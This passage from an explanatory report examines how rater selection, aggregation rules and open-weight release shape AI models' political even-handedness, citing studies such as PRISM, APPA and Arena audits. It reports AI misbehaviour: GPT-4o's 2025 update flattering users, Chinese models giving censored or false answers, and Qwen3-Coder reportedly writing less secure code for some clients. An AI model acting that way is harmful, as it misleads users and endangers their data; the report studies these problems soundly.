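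Preventing this completely can greatly reduce average welfare. A method is strategy-proof if no rater can ever do better by misreporting their preferences. With *k* raters, Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average welfare in the worst case, or 10% with ten raters. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which a strategy-proof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter, whatever the others prefer, or always choose between the same two options, even when neither is good.

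The paper's method limits how much a rater can gain by lying, though it doesn't remove the incentive. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median across raters for each feature of an answer, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. The incentive to lie shrinks as each rater supplies more ratings. However, the guarantee requires that the model can vary every feature independently, but it is hard to make an answer both shorter and more thorough. The method also needs a lot of data from each person, which a project with thousands of occasional volunteers might not have.

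### Averages, worst-served groups and adaptive weights

A developer can also keep each group's ratings separate until the last step, which shows which groups the model serves badly. The developer can then average the groups' scores or use a worst-group rule, which counts only the lowest score. This is similar to the rule that protected the worst-served community in the health chatbot example.

Adaptive rules give more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) make each group's weight proportional to e^((1 − h)/0.1), where *h* is the group's past score. Groups with past scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 would get weights of about 11%, 11% and 79%. The system takes roughly a weighted average of the groups' scores, and returns to plain averaging once those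 scores are similar enough.

Srewa and colleagues tested the rule in December 2025 on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with about two billion parameters. They used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and treated each country as a group. The model had to predict what share of people would choose each option, or rank the options by popularity. A central server sent the model's answers to the groups, and each group returned only scores, so the survey data stayed with the groups.

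On the ranking task, when the scores rewarded putting popular options in the right places, the adaptive rule's average score across countries was 0.61, compared with 0.58 for plain averaging and 0.53 for the worst-group rule. The worst-served country scored 0.45 under the adaptive rule and 0.47 under plain averaging, although Srewa and colleagues describe the adaptive rule as best for that country too. On the prediction task, the adaptive rule often only tied with plain averaging, probably because the countries' scores started out similar enough to trigger the return to plain averaging.

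The same team, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, refined the rule in *APPA* (April 2026). They report that the new version improved alignment with the worst-served group by up to 28% compared with averaging. They added two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B, and a second dataset, OpinionQA, which covers American demographic groups. The table gives the worst-served group's score on the ranking task, where 1 is a perfect match.

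| Survey and model | Original model | After fine-tuning | Averaging | Worst-group rule | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International, Gemma | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| International, Llama | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| International, Qwen | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| American, Gemma | 0.255 | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| American, Llama | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
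| American, Qwen | 0.218 | 0.239 | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

The 28% comes from the first row, where APPA raised the score from 0.359 to 0.461. But the original Gemma model scored 0.434 before fine-tuning made it worse, so APPA improved on the original by only 6%. On the American survey, APPA beat averaging by 2% to 10%, but the worst-group rule beat APPA for Llama and Qwen, and fine-tuning alone beat it for Gemma and Qwen. On the international prediction task, APPA beat averaging by about 4% for the two larger models and 15% for Qwen.

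APPA is a promising way to avoid neglecting a group, and it usually lowers average performance only slightly. But no people rated the model's answers in either study. A small predictor estimated how each group would respond, and the researchers also used its estimates as the correct answers in the final test. The model would therefore score better if it copied the predictor's mistakes. Predicting survey responses measures how representative a model is, and neither study tested whether the model's essays or explanations treat opposing sides evenly.

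### Several answers in place of one compromise

If the model can tell raters apart, it can give A to the 60% who like it best and B to the other 40%, so everyone gets their first choice.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to groups that overlap. A user might be young, rural and religious, and training a separate model for every combination of ten such traits could require 1,024 models. The paper's method trains one model that takes users' groups into account, using a single comparison from each user. It guarantees every group the same minimum distortion, D, that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. For groups whose members share a favourite answer, it guarantees distortion close to 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28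 for Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of the value its best single option would have given it, instead of 78%.

There is nothing wrong with giving people the coffee they like, but on a contested political question the same approach would give each camp an essay arguing its own side. People would be more satisfied, but no answer would be more even-handed. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Someone also has to choose the groups in advance, and a minority left off the list gets no guarantee of its own.

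Communities could also build separate models. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to friends splitting up between two restaurants so that nobody has to eat somewhere they dislike. But they note that separate models may divide people unnecessarily, that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that AI systems with different goals may conflict.

A developer can also keep several views within one system. Halpern and colleagues describe training a set of reward models that together reproduce the raters' disagreements. The developer can then pick one view at random for each answer or present several side by side. Random selection would make the system more representative, but each user would still get a one-sided answer. Only presenting the views together makes the individual answer more balanced.

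Getting several views on every question would be tedious, so the developer needs to know where raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method helps by learning a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on ratings that mixed two instructions, one to prefer helpful answers and one to prefer harmless ones, without telling the reward model which instruction each rating followed. The answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness ratings alone and 77% for the harmlessness ratings alone. A developer could use such a measure to find contested questions and offer several views only on those, but would still have to decide whether to include a view held by one rater in twenty.

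## Whose ratings are collected

Any rule for combining ratings can only use the ratings a project has collected. Some people can dominate those ratings by outnumbering other raters, rating far more answers each, or choosing which questions and answers raters see. Statistical corrections help when turnout or effort is uneven, but they can't add answers that no rater saw.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

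Early commercial chatbots relied on small teams of paid raters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor to ChatGPT. One of Anthropic's first preference datasets contains 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people, an average of almost 1,500 each, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAssistant, a project to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, asked the public for help. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that over 13,500 volunteers wrote requests and answers in 35 languages, ranked competing answers and gave 461,292 quality ratings.

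This group was much larger but not balanced. Of the 270 contributors who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. Only about 2% of contributors answered, and the team advertised the survey on the project's Discord server, where the most active people were most likely to see it. The true share of men may therefore be different, but it would have to be far lower for the group to be representative. Word of mouth also affected who joined. Spanish became one of the two main languages, alongside English, because prominent figures in the Spanish machine learning community publicized the project.

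An employer can avoid some of this by choosing whom to hire, but paying people doesn't guarantee variety either. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), 54% of the paid raters for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow were women, but 81% of the raters were white and all of them lived in the United Kingdom.

OpenAssistant's volunteers also contributed very unequal amounts. Kilcher and colleagues write that a few "power users" contributed "a significant proportion of the dataset", so it probably over-represents their values and interests. The project encouraged this by awarding points for completed tasks and publishing leaderboards of the top contributors.

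Even so, one model trained on the data gave more balanced and varied answers than ChatGPT in a small political test. Kilcher and colleagues, who gave it some of the questionnaires that another researcher had used on ChatGPT, call this result very preliminary. The variety of the volunteers is unlikely to explain it, since most of them were probably young men. In the project's guidelines, the organizers instructed anyone writing as the assistant to mention at least two common viewpoints when a user asked for its opinion, and instructed raters to set their personal beliefs aside. These instructions may have done more for balance than opening the project to everyone.

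### How the sample changes the preferred model

Measuring how much the choice of raters matters requires knowing who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) links ratings to detailed profiles of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In late 2023 these people talked to 21 models, partly about their own values and controversial subjects, and scored the answers from 1 to 100. The dataset includes American and British samples that roughly match the census for age, gender and ethnicity. All participants spoke English, and the full group was disproportionately white, Western and educated.

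The models' ranking depended on where the raters lived. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. The ranking also depended on the subject. An open model called Zephyr 7B did well on controversial topics but not when people could ask about anything. Some of these shifts may be chance, because random samples of 100 people often disagreed about which of the top ten models was best.

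Kirk and colleagues then simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew a group of participants, selected the model that the group rated highest on average, and checked how well other people liked it. Groups of 10 chose poor models more often than groups of 100. Groups of 100 American men made worse choices for the American sample as a whole than mixed-sex groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white Americans made better choices than racially mixed groups by the whole sample's average rating, but worse choices for people who weren't white.

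No choice of panel could have satisfied most people. Even the most popular model among Americans got the highest rating in only 45% of its comparisons, usually against three other models.

A representative panel might not favour even-handed answers either. Participants gave lower scores to answers containing phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and even lower scores to refusals. Both are ways for a model to avoid taking sides. These features, together with length and formatting, explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so the effect is limited, but training on the ratings of a representative public could still make a model somewhat more opinionated.

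A newer study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), divides people more finely. In it, 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. The three researchers work at Prolific, which recruits people for studies. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium, for instance, came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. The participants chose their own topics, so the small political difference doesn't mean that Democrats and Republicans would agree about answers on abortion.

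### What sampling and reweighting can repair

Petrova and colleagues used two standard remedies for uneven turnout. In stratified sampling, researchers divide the population into groups and recruit enough people from each. In reweighting, they give more weight to ratings from under-represented groups, so that each group's total influence matches its share of the population.

Suppose 890 men and 110 women compare two answers, and 60% of the men but only 30% of the women prefer the first. The first answer wins with 56.7% of the vote. If women are half the population, each woman's vote should count about eight times as much as each man's. Support for the first answer then falls to 45%, and it loses. This weighting reduces precision, because the 1,000 weighted votes are only about as informative as 390 votes from a balanced sample.

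The correction also assumes that the women who took part resemble the women who didn't. Suppose the female volunteers are mostly programmers, and 50% of these volunteers like the first answer, compared with only 30% of all women. Reweighting gives the first answer 55%, so it wins when it should lose. Stratified sampling has the same weakness because people in every group still choose whether to take part. Neither method can correct for an unrecorded trait, and reweighting can't represent a group that has no raters.

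Developers can more easily correct for people who rate far more than others. If 10 people rate 100 answers each and 90 people rate 10 each, the first 10 people supply 53% of the ratings. Dividing each rating's weight by the number of ratings that person gave reduces the first group's share to 10%. This only works if the developer can tell which ratings came from the same person. That is difficult in an open project that lets people rate anonymously, and one person can defeat the correction by using many accounts.

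### When the answers are all alike

Reweighting the ratings can't help people who were never shown an answer they liked. Developers usually generate the answers that raters compare by sampling from one or more language models, and if those models all give similar answers, raters have little to choose between.

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested this with nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants saw everyday requests and four answers to each. Two answers leaned towards opposite values. For example, one might offer religious comfort to someone struggling with a loss, while the other might offer purely secular advice. The third answer was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3.

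The researchers scored people's choices on two scales from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional to secular values, and the second from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the models' lowest scores.

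Zhang and colleagues' study updates an older line of research. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls covering 60 American demographic groups. They found that some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and that people over 65 were among the groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly. Zhang and colleagues cover more countries and use the free-form answers that people get from chatbots. An AI judge, GPT-4o, classified those answers and agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time.

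The newer study also provides evidence about even-handedness, because the judge compared each model's answer with a balanced one. The models consistently leaned to one side of the balanced answer, though less so in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and security-minded answers.

When a model produced four answers to a request in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained one that emphasized security. A religious rater who got a set with neither could only choose the least unsuitable answer.

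To test how this affects training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening requests from PRISM and had the AI judge always prefer one kind of answer, such as the more traditional one. This is like having raters who all want the same thing but sometimes make mistakes. On hand-labelled PRISM comparisons, the judge was right 86% of the time on the traditional–secular scale and 78% of the time on the other scale. The resulting fine-tuned models were still hardly more traditional than the originals. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, so drawing on many sources had not provided enough variety.

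Simply asking a single model to write four answers at once "that represent diverse values" worked much better. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one rose to 53%. After training on these sets, the models beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time at expressing whichever values the judge had favoured. Because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, the experiment shows that the models could learn the judge's preferences, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the trained models.

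Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where people disagree. The dataset is a much better basis for training than a set of near-identical answers. But someone still has to decide which values the answers should cover, and raters can't choose a view that the developer or its model has left out.

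### When users reward flattery

Even ratings from every user can mislead a developer if the question is badly chosen. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with several other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

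Before release, a few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and began withdrawing it three days later.

Here a handful of experts noticed a problem that a larger group of ordinary users had missed. This doesn't show that experts are better raters in general, since OpenAI also says that other testers were more concerned about tone and style. The trouble was that a thumbs-up records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, not whether it was accurate or fair. Reweighting the users by age or politics would probably not have helped much, because people in all groups like being flattered and agreed with. That preference is part of the shared bias, *c*, in the averaging formula.

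The same incentive could easily affect political slant, which OpenAI's account doesn't cover. If conservatives and liberals both reward a chatbot for agreeing with them, training on their ratings will teach it to side with whoever is asking.

### Chatbot Arena and unequal access

The best-known open vote on AI models takes place on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and learns the models' names only after voting. One strength of this procedure is that nobody can vote for a favourite company by name.

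No demographic profile of Arena's voters appears to have been published. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data reflect who chooses to use the site and vote. Users of a similar site run by the French government tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, according to *compar:IA* (2026). When Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Arena's data, OpenAI's GPT models did much better than among PRISM's participants, and open models such as Zephyr did worse. Differences between the voters may not be the only reason, since Arena's visitors ask more about code and practical tasks.

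The companies that enter models also have some control over the results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, and that Arena didn't require developers to publish all their scores. Publishing only the highest score can reward luck. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

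Developers also got very different amounts of data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and its official list of retired models had only 47 entries. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, but their findings rest largely on data that others can check.

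Arena's operator, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argues that every developer may test several versions and that larger companies submit more because they build more. It estimates that 50 private tests would raise a score by only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also points out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

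The two sides also argued about open models' share, though their figures are close. The operators put it at 40.9%. The researchers reported 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight models, which add up to 38.6%. The operators accused them of reporting only 8.8%, but that roughly matches the figure for fully open-source models alone.

The operators have a fair point about inflated scores, since fresh votes correct for luck. Their reply about unequal access to data is weaker. They confirm that they show the best models more often, and say this makes the site better for users. That may be true, but it also gives more public feedback to the companies that are already ahead.

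Some of the rules have since changed. Under Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive, and a public list records all retired models. Arena also adjusts its scores for how often each model appears. This reweighting is useful, but it doesn't make the voters more representative.

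Developers can still test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately, along with conversation data to help them improve their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year by June. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every private score and limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, for example three at a time, but the 2026 policy includes neither measure.

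## Open-weight models and their modified versions

Raters can influence a model only while its developer is collecting ratings. If the developer then publishes the weights, anyone who dislikes the model can modify it without asking permission. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and many smaller developers release models this way, often through Hugging Face, a website for sharing them.

### What publishing the weights changes

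Published weights let outsiders test a model as thoroughly as they like, keep an unchanged copy for years, and fine-tune it to answer differently. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says that the evaluators downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers, and warns that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results.

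Developers of open-weight models usually release the weights but not the training data. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a model is open source only if its developer also gives enough detail about the data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only about 39% in 2025. Outsiders can measure the slant of most new open-weight models, but without the data they can't trace it to particular documents or repeat the training with different ones.

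Releasing a model's weights doesn't change them, so an open-weight model starts with whatever slant its developer's choices gave it. Any gain in impartiality has to come from what other people do with the model afterwards.

### A copy that nobody else can alter

The best argument for open weights is that a company can change a closed chatbot at any moment, and its users may not find out until the answers look strange. For example, on May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok spent a few hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that it did so even when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics.

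According to xAI, someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever made the change got around xAI's usual review. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder (2025).

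People who run a downloaded model write their own system prompt, so a change like this could not have reached them. But a company can give users part of this protection without releasing weights. After the incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so the public could review each change, as IT-Online reports. This makes tampering easier to spot but doesn't stop the company from writing a bad prompt. In July 2025, xAI had to remove another instruction after Grok produced offensive posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

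An unchanged copy also keeps its original faults. If the developer later corrects a bias, people with the old version have to download the new one or correct their own copy. Anyone who uses an open-weight model through a hosting company's website still depends on that company's prompt and filters.

Open weights also protect access to models. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) contrasts them with GLM-5.2, a model released within days of the order that export orders can't block because anyone can download it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says both Anthropic models became available again on July 1.

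The order affected who could use the models, not how even-handedly they answered. But people who lose access to one model may switch to another with a stronger slant. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warned that companies and governments that find American models unreliable may adopt Chinese ones, which may be subject to state-directed censorship.

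### Censorship in Chinese open-weight models

Chinese models are a good test of whether publishing weights removes a slant, because the Chinese government openly requires one. Rules in effect since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Most of the questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that the government had censored on social media.

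The four models made in China refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, with DeepSeek's refusing about 36%. The five models made elsewhere refused at most 2.8%. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. A false answer like this can do more harm than a refusal, because a user who has never heard of Liu has no reason to doubt it.

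Pan and Xu think that the regulations are an important cause of the gap between Chinese and other models. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that Chinese models aren't just worse at answering questions. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study released before the regulations took effect, also refused least. But it was developed at a university, which may explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu acknowledge that their comparison can't prove what caused the gap. Some of the slant may also come from Chinese web text that the government censored before developers collected it.

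In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found a similar pattern. DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading talking points in 12% of its Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

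That December, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic. The evaluators had enlarged their question set by then, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for DeepSeek V3.1. Both sets of results show that a buyer who tests a model only in English will miss most of the slant.

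CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, security and safeguards but does not measure political censorship. In August, the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP criticized CAISI for no longer publishing censorship results (*Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). Private groups could still continue this work because the model's weights are public.

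*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, October 2026) reports results for 25 current models on hundreds of sensitive questions. Ozerov works at Vals AI, a model-testing company. DeepSeek's latest model still refuses often, but other recent Chinese models rarely do and instead endorse official positions. A test that counts only refusals would therefore make them look much freer than they are. The models do not always endorse official positions, though. When asked whether China violates human rights, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash began its answer with "Yes" and cited United Nations documentation.

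Context affected the answers too. Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, and the gap between the two languages was much larger for the Chinese models. Telling a model that a company in the United States was using it generally reduced its pro-China lean. Running Chinese models inside software for coding agents usually had the same effect.

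These tests don't fully measure impartiality. Ozerov's scale runs from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), and an answer counts as pro-China if it describes the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. A model that criticized China in every answer would score −1, but it would be no more impartial than a model that scored +1. CAISI tests for Chinese state narratives but not American ones.

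The German AI company Aleph Alpha came closer to measuring balance with a test on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time and otherwise repeated official doctrine, deflected or refused, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha has a commercial interest in the result because it develops language models itself, but the range agrees with Ozerov's findings.

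Downloading a model can remove one layer of censorship. The public research project SpeechMap tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models in May 2025 and got an unusual number of errors from the commercial version, Qwen-Max. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that SpeechMap interpreted these errors as evidence of a second filter on the company's servers. Someone running an open-weight Qwen3 model on their own computer would avoid that filter, but SpeechMap found that those models were themselves broadly censored on topics critical of China.

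### What R1 1776 removed and what it left

Anyone may try to remove such a slant with further training. The American search company Perplexity tried this in early 2025 with DeepSeek-R1 and named the result R1 1776, after the year of American independence. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts first identified about 300 topics censored in China. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognize text on those topics, used it to find 40,000 prompts in several languages, and fine-tuned the model on prompts paired with suitable answers.

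To test the model, Perplexity wrote more than 1,000 examples. Human annotators and AI judges estimated how likely the model was to evade each question or give what Perplexity's *R1 1776* calls "overly sanitized" responses. Perplexity describes the finished model as unbiased and fully uncensored, and reports that it reasons as well as the original.

A test for evasion can't establish that a model is unbiased. A model could pass by answering every question about Taiwan with a one-sided case for independence. Perplexity also chose topics that are censored in China, so the fine-tuning didn't target any slant the model might have on American politics or gender. It replaced the Chinese government's idea of an acceptable answer with Perplexity's. Most readers outside China will consider this a big improvement, and it is one on plain facts, such as whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in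 1989. On questions of value, an American company decided how the model should answer, much as DeepSeek had before.

Compressing the model can also undo part of the correction. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, compared two versions of a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. One stored each weight in 16 bits, and the other had been compressed to 8 bits to save memory. The compressed version refused 10 groups of topics, many politically sensitive in China, that the 16-bit version answered. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed version replied that it could not answer.

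A likely reason is that fine-tuning often changes weights by very small amounts, which rounding can erase. Suppose the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.01. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.500 to 0.504, both values would be stored as 0.50, and the correction would disappear. A model has billions of weights, and rounding affects each one differently, so this is only a sketch of how the old behaviour could return.

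The problem reached paying customers. One of Perplexity's engineers confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company had evaluated the full version during development but was running the compressed one in its online service. Perplexity fixed this by April 8, 2025. Outsiders discovered the fault largely because they could run both versions themselves, which is an advantage of openness. But many people use compressed copies, so a developer's test results for the full model may not apply to the model they have.

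The reported improvements from newer attempts are large, but most come from tests by the companies that modified the models. Interpretic AI put 113 sensitive questions from Pan and Xu's set to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Another language model judged 98 of the answers (86.7%) to be censored. After Interpretic edited the weights, the number fell to 4 (3.5%). The company hasn't published its code or named the judging model. It also cautions that a substantive answer may still be wrong.

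Hirundo, which sells fixes for open-weight models, reported a fall from 46.6% to 4.0% on its own 500-question test for censorship, bias and propaganda. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, which describes both projects, found no independent replication of either by November 1, 2026. However, Ozerov independently tested some modified Qwen models and found that they leaned less towards China, but that the original slant "can still creep out."

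People can also avoid some of an open model's censorship by training a new model on its answers, a method called distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". A single pair of answers can't show how much censorship distillation usually removes.

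### Uneven treatment outside political questions

A model can also treat people unequally in work unrelated to political opinions. Hirundo asked Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to write the same web service many times and changed only the sentence that named the client. Automated attacks succeeded against 70% of the versions for an American defence contractor and 59% of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the versions for a Hong Kong pro-democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private data, compared with about a third for a neutral client.

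If this result holds up, it is a worse breach of impartiality than a slanted essay, because the client can't detect it by reading the answer. However, Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it chose because it showed the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a small trial. Choosing a task this way tends to exaggerate the effect. Hirundo also says it can't tell whether the difference was deliberate.

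After retraining, the three main gaps were no longer statistically significant, but a gap between the American contractor and the neutral client still was. Correcting the model's political answers therefore doesn't necessarily make its other work fair.

### Adding a slant on purpose

Fine-tuning can add a slant as well as remove one. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-weight version of R1 by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3, whose weights are published. Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's version refused questions on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, while the original Llama answered them. Perplexity then fine-tuned DeepSeek's version again to undo the refusals.

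Rozado (2024) showed in *The political preferences of LLMs* that fine-tuning on a modest amount of politically aligned text could move a model to a chosen political position. He first gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, both open and closed, and most came out left of centre. He then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make new versions of one of its closed models, including a left-wing one and a right-wing one. Open weights are therefore not necessary for this kind of fine-tuning, but they remove the company's power to refuse it.

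A modified model can still differ from what its developer wanted. The social network Gab's chatbot was meant to be conservative but gave mostly left-leaning arguments. Developers need good tests whether they want to add a slant or remove one.

### Whether open models lean more than closed ones

Open-weight models did worse than the best closed ones in even-handedness tests by Anthropic and by Fisher and colleagues. But the models also differed in size, training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

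For answers about China, the developer's country seems to matter more than openness. Meta's openly released Llama 2 refused at most 2.8% of Pan and Xu's questions, while Baidu's Ernie Bot, then available only as an online service, refused about 32%. In Ozerov's ranking, the six models that lean most towards China are all Chinese, but another Chinese model, MiMo V2.6 Pro, ranks below Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

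A model's country of origin doesn't fully explain its refusal rate either, since the three Chinese models released after the rules took effect refused between 32% and 60% of the time. Their training evidently made a large difference.

A cleaner comparison would use one developer's open and closed models. CAISI's 2025 evaluation included such a pair, OpenAI's gpt-oss and GPT-5, although these also differ in size and training. The cleanest comparison would test the same weights twice, once downloaded and once through the developer's own service, so that any difference would come from prompts, filters and compression. So far, the evidence gives no good reason to expect that making a model downloadable makes it more or less impartial.

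### How few base models lie behind the copies

Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Longpre and colleagues found that their variety increased for a while. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell steeply as hobbyists and online communities published their own models, many of them for making images. The share of all downloads that went to companies' models fell from about 70% to 37%.

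In 2025, downloads began to concentrate again. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together received 14% of downloads of models less than a year old. China's share of these downloads reached 17.1%, ahead of the United States at 15.8%.

The largest single publisher was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of recent downloads. It converts other developers' models into formats that run more easily on ordinary computers. Together with two similar groups, it accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Converting a Qwen model in this way doesn't change the views it expresses.

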